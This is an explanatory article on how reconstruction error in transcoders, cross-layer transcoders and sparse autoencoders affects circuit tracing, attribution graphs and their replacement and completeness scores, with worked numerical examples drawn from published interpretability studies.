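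A transcoder with $k$ active features responds to a small change in its input along at most $k$ directions, while the MLP it imitates may respond along many more. Paulo and colleagues added a direct linear path to supply part of the difference:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}.$$

They measured the percentage by which splicing raised the model's cross-entropy:

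| Model | L0 | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The features stayed as easy to describe as those of ordinary transcoders, and easier than those of SAEs. However, Paulo and colleagues trained ordinary transcoders only on the smallest model, so the evidence for the skip connection itself comes from that model alone. On that model, doubling L0 made the ordinary transcoder's output worse, which suggests that at least one of these baselines had not trained well. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a direct path to corrected neurons, FVU fell but KL divergence did not, so whether such a path improves the output may depend on the method.

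The skip connection also shifts part of the MLP's output from the error to a dense matrix that Paulo and colleagues did not interpret. Because this matrix is linear, a circuit analysis can still calculate how an earlier feature acts through it. Paulo and colleagues expect this to work well but ran no circuit experiments. Reports of a skip transcoder's FVU would be more useful if they also stated how much of the output passes through the matrix, because a low error no longer means that the features explain most of the output.

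### Cross-layer decoders

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) mainly improve circuit graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs had lower reconstruction error than per-layer transcoders, but the graph scores differed more. On a representative prompt, the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes does not come from errors, was 0.80 for a CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. The replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that can be traced to the input tokens through features alone, was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders.

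Shorter paths can explain why only one of these scores changed much. On another prompt, which asks for the country of Copenhagen by analogy, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT represented the whole chain with features at layer 1. The average path to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If features supply 80% of the input at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% of the influence passes through features alone. If they supply 78% at each of 3.7 steps, about 40% does. This rough calculation combines two prompts, but its results are close to the measured replacement scores even though it assumes nearly the same error at each step. A shortened path may also skip steps that the original model takes.

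Each CLT feature needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to, which on average multiplies its decoder parameters by about half the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 hours. They still found CLTs at least as good as separate transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features.

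Open tools now make smaller CLTs practical. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report that their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explain 70 to 80% of the variance, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so squared error remains the training target.

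### Replacing several layers of the residual stream

Splicing SAEs into several layers at once lets their errors interact, as they do when transcoders replace every MLP. Poduval and colleagues designed residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) for this case. They fit a linear map with an offset from one selected layer to the next and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r_2 = x_2 - (A x_1 + c), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = A\hat{x}_1 + c + \hat{r}_2.$$

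If an error at the first layer shifts the second activation roughly as the map predicts, subtracting $A\hat{x}_1 + c$ removes the shift before the second SAE encodes the activation. The shift returns in the final reconstruction, whose error is $A e_1 + (r_2 - \hat{r}_2)$. An early error therefore still reaches later layers, but it disturbs their encoders less.

ReSAEs reconstructed activations worse than ordinary SAEs, with an FVU of 14 to 22% on Pythia-1.4B compared with 10 to 18%, but they gave better outputs in most settings. On Gemma 2 9B, with four to seven layers replaced in one pass and 160 active features per layer, ReSAEs added 0.74 to 1.09 nats of loss, while ordinary SAEs added 1.59 to 2.37. Even an added loss of 0.74 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than half. On Pythia, ReSAEs did better only with 160 or more active features, and ordinary SAEs did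 better with the fewest active features tested.

The comparison may favor ReSAEs because they can use more features to reconstruct the last selected layer. An ordinary SAE reconstructs that layer from $k$ active features. A ReSAE also uses features from the earlier dictionaries, through the linear maps, so with four selected layers it can use up to $4k$. The last reconstruction overwrites the residual stream, so the earlier reconstructions affect the output only through that one. A baseline that can use equally many features at the last layer would show how much of the gain comes from the new training target.

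ReSAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs at removing a misleading cue from a classifier by deleting the features associated with it. They scored lower in all eight comparisons on Pythia. Ordinary SAEs scored only between −0.04 and 0.05, but ReSAEs scored as low as −0.12. Poduval and colleagues suggest that deleting ReSAE features at several layers can also remove information that the task needs. A dictionary with lower added loss is therefore not necessarily better for predicting the effect of deleting a feature.

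The table compares skip transcoders and CLTs with ordinary per-layer transcoders, and every other method with an ordinary SAE. A dash means the studies discussed here report no result.

| Method | FVU | Output | Graph scores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary | Lower, toward a floor | Better | Better, with diminishing returns | Compute, narrower features |
| Higher L0 | Lower | Usually better | – | More features to read |
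| Gradient pursuit | 3–5% lower | – | – | Slow search on every token |
| Earlier dictionaries | Predict 6–10% of the error | – | – | Many small connections |
| End-to-end SAE | Higher | Added loss more than 55% lower | – | 2–3.5 times the training time, possibly a different computation |
| KL fine-tune | Little change | Added loss 20–50% lower | – | Mixed effects on feature tests |
| Skip transcoder | Lower | Added loss 41–60% lower on Pythia-160M | – | An uninterpreted matrix |
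| CLT | Lower | Top token matches more often | Replacement 0.61 instead of 0.37 in one example | More parameters, possibly skipped steps |
| ReSAE | Higher | Added loss about half on Gemma 2 9B | – | Worse at low L0 and at removing misleading cues |

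## How circuit tracing carries the error

A circuit analysis explains a behavior as a chain of features, each of which helps activate the next. Reconstruction error leaves gaps in this chain because the features don't capture everything each layer passes on. An analysis that dropped the error would describe the spliced model, which can behave differently from the original. Researchers therefore include the error in the circuit as a separate node, which preserves the model's behavior but leaves part of the circuit unexplained.

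### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) attach SAEs to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. At each token, every feature and every error vector is a node. Including the error vectors keeps the model's output unchanged.

To find the nodes that matter for a behavior, they compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They also choose a number $m$ that measures the behavior, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the first prompt runs with that one node set to its value on the second:

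$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{clean} \mid do(a = a_{patch})\big) - m(x_{clean}).$$

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node. A gradient gives an estimate for all nodes at once:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean}).$$

The estimate fails where the gradient changes between the two values. Suppose $m = \max(0, a - 1)$ and the node's value $a$ goes from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was accurate for both features and errors in most of the model, but too small in the earliest layers. They therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 1 at half of those points, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect.

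For a feature, $a$ is a single number, but for an error node it is a vector, and the estimate adds up the contributions of all its coordinates. If the error changes by (0.2, 0.6) between the prompts and the gradient is (2, −1), the contributions are 0.4 and −0.6, and the estimated effect is −0.2. An error node with a small estimated effect can therefore contain large contributions that cancel.

Marks and colleagues average the estimates over many pairs of prompts and discard every node below a threshold. They filter the edges between nodes in the same way, and the remaining nodes and edges form the circuit. They noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs.

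### Removing error nodes, and the faithfulness of 0.21

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset and measure the behavior again. Faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 nats and the empty circuit by 0, a circuit that prefers it by 0.84 nats has a faithfulness of 0.21.

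In the version published in 2025, Marks and colleagues tested four kinds of subject-verb agreement on Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and on Gemma 2 2B. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. They also built circuits from neurons, which leave no reconstruction error, but it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia's performance and about 50,000 to explain half of Gemma's.

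The comparison favors feature circuits, because an error node counts as one node even though it holds as many numbers as the activation itself (2,304 in Gemma's residual stream). Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted both models and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage, which is unsurprising because each of these outputs is only one addition to the residual stream.

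However, the errors alone are not sufficient. When Marks and colleagues kept every error node and removed only a few of the circuit's features, the models also lost their ability to choose the right verb. The behavior therefore depends on features and errors together, so we cannot split it into an interpretable part and an uninterpretable part that work independently.

The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpret in detail have a faithfulness of only 0.21. The researchers tuned the threshold to give a small circuit with a faithfulness above 0.2, so this figure reflects how many nodes they were willing to label rather than the best their SAEs allow. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girl", the circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma.

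The labeled nodes suggest a sensible algorithm. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the relative clause, where the model uses that information to choose the verb. But these nodes reproduce only about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb. Predictions based on this algorithm would often be right, but mainly because the model usually chooses the correct verb, so their accuracy is weak evidence for the circuit.

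Other search methods find small circuits with much higher scores. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports one with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 features. Its method places SAEs at intervals in the residual stream and optimizes which features to keep, instead of ranking them by estimated effect. The two scores are comparable only if both tests treat SAE errors the same way.

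An average faithfulness can also hide failures on individual prompts. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with a circuit of about 1,000 nodes and got an average of 0.83. Many prompts scored far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the model gave the two verbs nearly equal probability and the denominator was close to zero. The average fell to 0.53 when they kept only the third or so of prompts on which the model was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. They selected nodes with the simpler gradient estimate, so their figures do not correct the original ones. A forecaster should still look at the distribution of scores as well as the mean.

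### Building the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues also put errors into the graph as nodes, but they use transcoders and hold each error constant. For one prompt, they build a local replacement model, which one can describe in four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token, record the attention patterns, the numbers that normalization divides by, and the MLP output $y$.
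2. Replace each MLP with transcoder features, whose decoders produce the reconstruction $\hat{y}$.
3. Fix the attention patterns and the divisors at their recorded values.
4. Add the error $e = y - \hat{y}$ to each reconstruction as a constant.

The third step makes the connections between features linear by fixing the attention weights and the normalization divisors. Attention adds up vectors from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the input. Once those weights are fixed, doubling a vector doubles its contribution. Normalization divides an activation by a measure of its size, so with a fixed divisor it only rescales the activation. The only nonlinear parts left are the features' activation functions.

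The attribution graph for the prompt has nodes for its tokens, active features, errors and likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target. For a cross-layer transcoder, which writes to several layers,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}.$$

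$W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the direction that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J$ collects all the linear paths between them, through the residual stream and through attention heads with fixed patterns. An error node has no separate strength, so its edge uses the error vector itself:

$$A_{e \to t} = e^{\top} J\, W_{enc,t}.$$

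The sum of all edges into a feature equals its pre-activation, which is the number that the encoder computes before applying the threshold.

### A two-layer example

In a simple example, a transcoder has two active features at layer 1, and a feature T at layer 2 reads the direction (1, 1) at the same token. The original MLP at layer 1 outputs (1.9, 1.1). We ignore attention and normalization, and assume the token itself adds nothing directly to T.

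| Source at layer 1 | Vector it writes | Edge to T |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A, strength 2 | 2 × (0.5, 0.2) = (1.0, 0.4) | 1.4 |
| Feature B, strength 1 | 1 × (0.6, −0.2) = (0.6, −0.2) | 0.4 |
| Error node | (0.3, 0.9) | 1.2 |
| Total | (1.9, 1.1) | 3.0 |

T's pre-activation is 3.0, of which 1.8 comes from features and 1.2 from the error node. The error makes up 19% of the squared length of the MLP output but 40% of T's input, because it is more closely aligned with T's input direction than the features' part of the output is.

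This breakdown is exact within the local replacement model. A contributes more than B, and removing A while holding everything else fixed would lower T's pre-activation to 1.6. If T activates only when its pre-activation exceeds 2, neither the features nor the error could activate it alone. This is one way that removing either one can destroy a behavior, as in the circuits for verb agreement.

The breakdown does not show where the 1.2 came from. It could come from one concept that the dictionary lacks, from many small contributions, or from two inputs of 5 and −3.8 that partly cancel. The graph also does not show which words in the prompt produced it. Suppose A responds to the word "Copenhagen" and the original MLP computes part of the missing vector from the same word. The path through A then understates how much T depends on "Copenhagen", but a reader cannot tell this from the graph.

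On another prompt, A and B could have the same strengths while the error node contributes 0 instead of 1.2. T's pre-activation would then be 1.8, and T would be inactive, even though the two labeled features look identical on both prompts. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the features explain, or how often a prediction based on them would be right.

### Why a trace stops at an error node

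An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the fourth step fixed its value as a constant. Changing an earlier feature in the local replacement model therefore leaves the error the same, but in the original model the error is $\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$ and changes whenever $x$ does. Giving the error node incoming edges would require a linear account of the MLP, which is the component the transcoder is supposed to replace.

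A researcher can trace T back through A and B to earlier features and eventually to words in the prompt, but the trace through the error node ends at layer 1. Errors also cut off longer paths, since each feature on the way back may have an error among its inputs. The replacement and completeness scores summarize how much of a graph these errors affect.

In the worst cases, the error leaves almost nothing to trace. Ameisen and colleagues describe a harmful request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Features related to refusal are active where the model begins its answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what in the request led to the refusal. Large errors are expected here because the prompt is far from the transcoder's training text. Forecasts about attempts to get around a model's safeguards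 often involve unusual prompts like this one.

The graph also leaves out some computation that error nodes do not cover. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features at the correct option. It did not show how the model identified that option as correct, because this happened through attention. A graph built with a perfect transcoder would have no error nodes, but it would still have this gap.

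### Exact agreement by construction

A local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt researchers built it for. Both models start from the same token vectors. Because the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, the first transcoder receives the same input as the first MLP, and adding the error $e$ to the transcoder's output $\hat{y}$ gives the MLP's output $y$ whatever the transcoder computes. The next layer then starts from the same activation, and so on to the output. The match is therefore no evidence of a good transcoder, since one that always outputs zero would also produce it.

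The match also does not help predict the model's output, because the constants come from the run that it reproduces. On a prompt of 20 tokens, the 18-layer research model needs 340 error vectors, one per token for each of its 17 MLPs. Calculating them requires first running the original model on the prompt, which already gives the output. Similarly, adding each point's residual to a line fitted to ten points reproduces all ten exactly, but the residuals do not help predict an eleventh.

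A forecaster who has not run the original model on a new prompt has no error vectors for that prompt. They can use only the ordinary replacement model, whose outputs match the original model's much less often.

Ameisen and colleagues add that two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. Perturbation tests measure how fast the replacement model diverges from the original.

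In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used graphs from the same algorithm as a source of hypotheses. They traced why Qwen-3 14B writes "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" and found features for "accountant" that promote "an" before the model has written the noun. The direct effects in their graphs are exact, given the attention patterns and normalization divisors, but Hanna and Ameisen still tested the explanation by changing the features in the model. Setting such features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an" and had almost no effect on its choice of "a".

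### Removing errors and restoring later features

Marks and colleagues use gradients to compute the edges into error nodes in their graphs. Kutsyk and colleagues used these edges to study what error nodes do in the Gemma 2 2B circuit for sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". At the last word, the residual stream's error nodes mostly influenced error nodes in the next layers, but one at layer 17 strongly influenced a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. The error nodes' estimated effects fell sharply after that.

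Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the errors contain unfinished versions of this feature. Under the cross-layer superposition hypothesis, a model can build a feature over several layers, so an SAE at one layer may not detect it until it is complete. If so, removing the errors should prevent the model from forming the feature, and restoring the finished feature should repair the damage.

They set the residual stream's error nodes at the last word to their average values, except in the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Then they restored selected features at later layers to the values they had in an undisturbed run:

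| Restored features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| "Plural subject" at layer 18 | No improvement |
| 25 features at layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| 25 features at each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.9 |
| 3 features at each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

Restoring the single feature did nothing, so the original hypothesis failed. Restoring a few dozen features undid most of the damage, but restoring features only at layers 16 and 17 helped much less. Most of the errors' influence on the verb therefore seems to pass through readable features around layers 18 to 21.

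The model may still need the errors, because the restored values came from a run in which the errors were present and so already include whatever the errors contributed. Restoring features close to the output can also nearly supply the answer directly. The experiment indicates where the errors' influence becomes readable, but not what the errors contain.

Someone who runs the model and reads these later features may predict the verb well. Explaining how those features arose from the word "girls" is harder, because that part of the computation depends on error nodes. In the final layer, restoring features did not make up for the missing error. This fits the circuit's structure, because that error feeds directly into the output probabilities, with no later layer in between.

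Kutsyk and colleagues also removed errors from four layers at a time without restoring anything. Removing them from layers 14 to 17 had the largest effect, while removing them from any four consecutive layers from 18 onward had little effect. The errors in those later layers may still matter, because other parts of a model often compensate for a missing one. Without restoration, setting errors to zero did more damage than setting them to their average, which suggests that some of their content is common to all these sentences. With restoration, zero gave better results than the average, which Kutsyk and colleagues found counterintuitive.

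### Competing accounts of what the errors hold

A simpler explanation is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. Kutsyk and colleagues doubt this, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. The objection is not very strong, because the residual stream carries much of its content forward unchanged, and SAEs trained in the same way may miss the same things at each layer. That would also explain why error nodes mostly connect to other error nodes. Kutsyk and colleagues also raise the possibility that the errors hold redundant mechanisms from earlier in training, but removing the errors does more harm than one would expect from removing a backup.

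They also tried to read the errors with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from an activation. The test sentences were claims by "Alice" or "Bob" about which country a city is in. The probes had to detect the speaker, the word "not", whether the claim was true, and combinations such as exactly one of two properties being present. They thought such combinations might be too rare for an SAE to learn and would end up in the error.

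In the first tests, probes on the error were more accurate than probes on the reconstruction, but this was also true for simple properties, and the probes on the reconstruction did very well too. In a second set of tests, a better training method raised accuracy everywhere, and the error's advantage over the full residual stream disappeared. The first result probably came from poorly tuned probes, and it gives no good reason to think that the error specializes in combined properties.

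A commenter on the post asked how the restoration results relate to Engels and colleagues' division of the error into linear and nonlinear parts. If only the nonlinear part matters, the errors may carry no information about the sentence and just keep activations in the range that later layers can process. If the linear part matters, the errors may contain weak signals spread over several dimensions. An SAE would gain little from learning these signals, because they would take up many features for a small improvement in reconstruction.

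One of the post's authors replied that the first explanation conflicts with another finding. Replacing an error node's value with its value from the sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one pushes the model toward the other verb form. An error that only kept activations normal should have about the same effect whichever sentence it came from. The reader agreed that this weakens the explanation, but noted that both explanations could be partly true. Repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors removed separately would help decide between them.

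## Scoring how much of an attribution graph rests on error

Ameisen and colleagues summarize each attribution graph, which can have thousands of nodes, with two numbers, the replacement score and the completeness score. Both depend on how much each node influences the output through all paths. Counting error nodes or measuring the length of their error vectors is a poor guide to how much of the graph they affect, because a small error close to the output may matter more than a large one far from it.

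### From edges to influence

The first step turns the edges into each node into shares. If $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge from node $s$ to node $t$, the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$ is

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|}.$$

The shares into any node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, so a node that supplies half the input of a feature that supplies 60% of the output has an influence of 0.3 along that path. The matrix $A$ holds all paths of one step, $A^2$ all paths of two steps, and so on. Adding them gives the influence matrix:

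$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model, which limits the length of any path. A graph usually covers several possible next tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues average the influence over them, weighted by probability. In *circuit-tracer*, the open library described by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), a graph covers the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already account for 95% of the probability.

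In a small example graph, the only output gets 60% of its input from a feature and 40% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a token and half from a second error node.

| Node | Direct influence on the output | Influence through the feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |
| Error node at the output | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| Token | – | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
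| Error node at the feature | – | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

### The two scores

The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens, here 0.30. Every path traced back from the output ends either at a token or at an error node, so the error nodes account for the other 0.70.

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node $t$ that has inputs, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes, and let $I_t$ be its influence on the output. The output itself has an influence of 1. Then

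$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

In the example, the output gets 0.6 of its input from something other than an error, and the feature gets 0.5. The completeness score is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.56.

A random walk shows how the scores differ. The walk starts at the output and steps backward from each node to one of that node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to the input's share, until it reaches a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token. The completeness score is the share of all steps, over many walks, that do not land on an error node. In the example, a walk takes 1.6 steps on average and ends at an error node 70% of the time, so 44% of steps (0.7 out of 1.6) land on an error node.

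If $R$ is the replacement score and $n$ is the average number of steps, it follows that

$$1 - C = \frac{1 - R}{n}.$$

The completeness score is therefore never lower than the replacement score, and the gap between them grows with the length of the paths.

The completeness score of 0.56 depends on how the program treats tokens and error nodes. These have no inputs, so none of their input comes from errors, and a program could count them as fully explained, which would raise the small graph's score to 0.73. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published covers influence and pruning but not this choice. However, their scores for one CLT graph, 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, fit the convention used for the 0.56 score. Under that convention, their scores imply that paths average about 2 steps. If tokens and error nodes counted as fully explained, the average would be about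 1, which would mean that almost every path ran straight from a token or an error to the output. Completeness scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs make the same choice.

### Published scores

Those two scores and the per-layer transcoders' scores of 0.37 and 0.78 all come from a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer research model continues with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues separately plotted averages over a test set of 260 prompts and found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders gave the largest improvement.

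Together, the scores support the earlier explanation that the CLT's advantage comes mostly from shorter paths. Errors make up nearly the same share of the weighted input in both graphs, 20% for the CLT and 22% for the per-layer transcoders, but the average path is about 2.0 steps long for the CLT and 2.9 for the per-layer transcoders.

The CLT-Forge scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 are higher, but Draye and colleagues give them only as round figures for two models together. The one graph they show, for GPT-2 on the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. The choice of convention can't explain much of the difference from Anthropic's example, because even if the 0.95 counts tokens and errors as fully explained, the stricter convention would lower it only to about 0.93.

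Better reconstruction doesn't explain the difference either. Draye and colleagues' CLTs leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with about 11.5% for the CLT behind the "telephone" graph. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the model was confident, whereas naming the opposite of "large" is easy. The models also differ in depth and size. A forecaster comparing two dictionaries should compute both scores on the same model and prompts.

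### Pruned nodes count as error

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. They then recalculate influence in the smaller graph, score each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The *circuit-tracer* library uses the same two thresholds by default, according to its PyPI page.

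The scores for a pruned graph treat the removed nodes as errors. Suppose that in the small example the output's 0.6 comes from two features, one supplying 0.5 and the other 0.1, each with the same mix of token and error inputs as before. Removing the smaller feature lowers the replacement score from 0.30 to 0.25 and the completeness score from 0.56 to 0.50, even though the dictionary has not changed and the removed feature may be easy to interpret.

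For an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report how completeness falls as the threshold becomes stricter:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

All these graphs come from the same model, dictionary and prompt. A larger graph from the same run scores 0.87, so pruning accounts for at least 0.17 of the completeness missing at the default setting. Both reconstruction error and pruning therefore lower a pruned graph's score. Reporting the unpruned score as well would separate the two effects.

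Long prompts can raise the same problem before pruning begins. Longer prompts have more active features, so researchers sometimes build the graph outward from the output and stop at a fixed number of nodes. During this process, Ameisen and colleagues count unexplored nodes as errors. PyPI lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, which a 100-token prompt would exceed if more than 75 features were active on each token.

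The diagrams in papers are usually even smaller, because researchers pick out the nodes that interest them and group similar ones. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a prompt as a math problem. A score for the full graph therefore does not apply to the simplified diagram.

### An old dictionary on an edited model

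Developers often change a model after someone has trained a dictionary on it. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, measured how a small change affects the scores. They edited one fact at a time in Gemma 2 2B using MEMIT, a method that rewrites a stored fact by changing MLP weights. One edit changed the model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then built graphs for the original and edited models with the same 426,000-feature CLT, which had been trained on the original model.

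Over 20 edits, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. The scores fell on both the edited prompt and its paraphrases. They hardly changed on "neighborhood" prompts, which ask about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other places in Paris.

The way transcoder errors arise explains why a successful edit lowers the scores. If the edit changes the function that an MLP computes from $\mathrm{MLP}$ to $\mathrm{MLP}'$, the error at the first edited layer becomes

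$$e' = \mathrm{MLP}'(x) - \hat{y} = e + \big(\mathrm{MLP}'(x) - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\big).$$

The edit doesn't change the input $x$ to this layer, so the CLT produces the same reconstruction $\hat{y}$, and everything the edit adds goes into the error. Later layers receive a changed input, and their existing features can respond to it. In the Eiffel Tower example, features for Italy and for phrases like "in Rome" became active. A reader would find these features sensible for the new answer, but the replacement score was only 0.49, so about half of the influence on that answer began at error nodes.

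Friedman and Song read the gap between the two drops as a sign that error nodes absorb what the CLT can no longer model. The fall in the replacement score is evidence for this, but the gap adds little because it follows from how the two scores are defined. In a graph whose walks average four steps, a drop of 0.3 in replacement corresponds to a drop of only 0.075 in completeness. Someone who monitored only completeness could easily overlook a replacement drop of this size.

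Ordinary tests on general text can also miss it. Friedman and Song fine-tuned the CLT on the edited model's activations over Wikipedia text and planned to stop once its loss on that text matched the loss before the edit. All 20 runs stopped at the first check, after 100 training steps, and the scores recovered very little. The runs were too short, and the text mentioned the edited fact too rarely, to show whether fine-tuning can repair the CLT. Training on prompts about that fact would be a fairer test.

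Further edits lowered the replacement score on edited prompts, mostly within the first ten edits. The score was 0.47 after one edit, 0.36 after ten, and about 0.35 after a thousand. Over the same range, completeness fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, while the number of active features per token rose almost sevenfold.

Comparing graphs from before and after an edit is also difficult. Across 500 single edits, about 94% of the feature nodes in the edited model's graph had been inactive in the original's. The share fell to 14% when Friedman and Song kept only changes larger than 99% of those on neighborhood prompts, whose answers the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. Most of the apparent differences were therefore no larger than the changes on those prompts.

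The results come from one model, one CLT and one editing method, and ordinary fine-tuning may behave differently. It changes more weights, but may also rely more on features the model already has. Still, an old dictionary can work well on average and fail on the behavior that changed, which is often the behavior someone wants to predict. Its scores on prompts about that behavior are then more informative than its average error.

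### What the scores leave out

The scores use absolute values, so inputs that cancel each other still count in full. Suppose the output receives +4 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node, and both features trace back entirely to tokens. The replacement score is 8/9, or 0.89, even though the features cancel and the whole net effect comes from the error. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative that sets negative edges to zero, which would still give 0.80 here. Two large errors that cancel can also make a good explanation score poorly.

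Inactive features do not appear in the graph, even when the model's answer depends on their being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default for questions about unknown people, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for the Jordan prompt alone would omit them without lowering either score.

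An active feature counts as explained whether or not anyone understands it. Ameisen and colleagues describe the gap between their labels and what the features represent as another major source of error. If a researcher labels a feature "sport" when it responds only to team sports, the label may lead to wrong predictions of how the model handles text about tennis, but the score is the same as it would be with a correct label.

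A replacement score of 0.61 describes a share of influence on one prompt, not the share of forecasts based on the graph that will be right. Calculating it requires first running the original model on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in training and to find prompts on which their method works badly. A forecaster can likewise use them to decide which graphs to distrust, but needs a separate test of whether influence predicts the effect of removing a feature.

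### Frozen attention

The largest omission comes from holding attention patterns fixed. The scores count an edge that carries information from one token to another as fully explained, although the graph does not show why the model attended to the first token.

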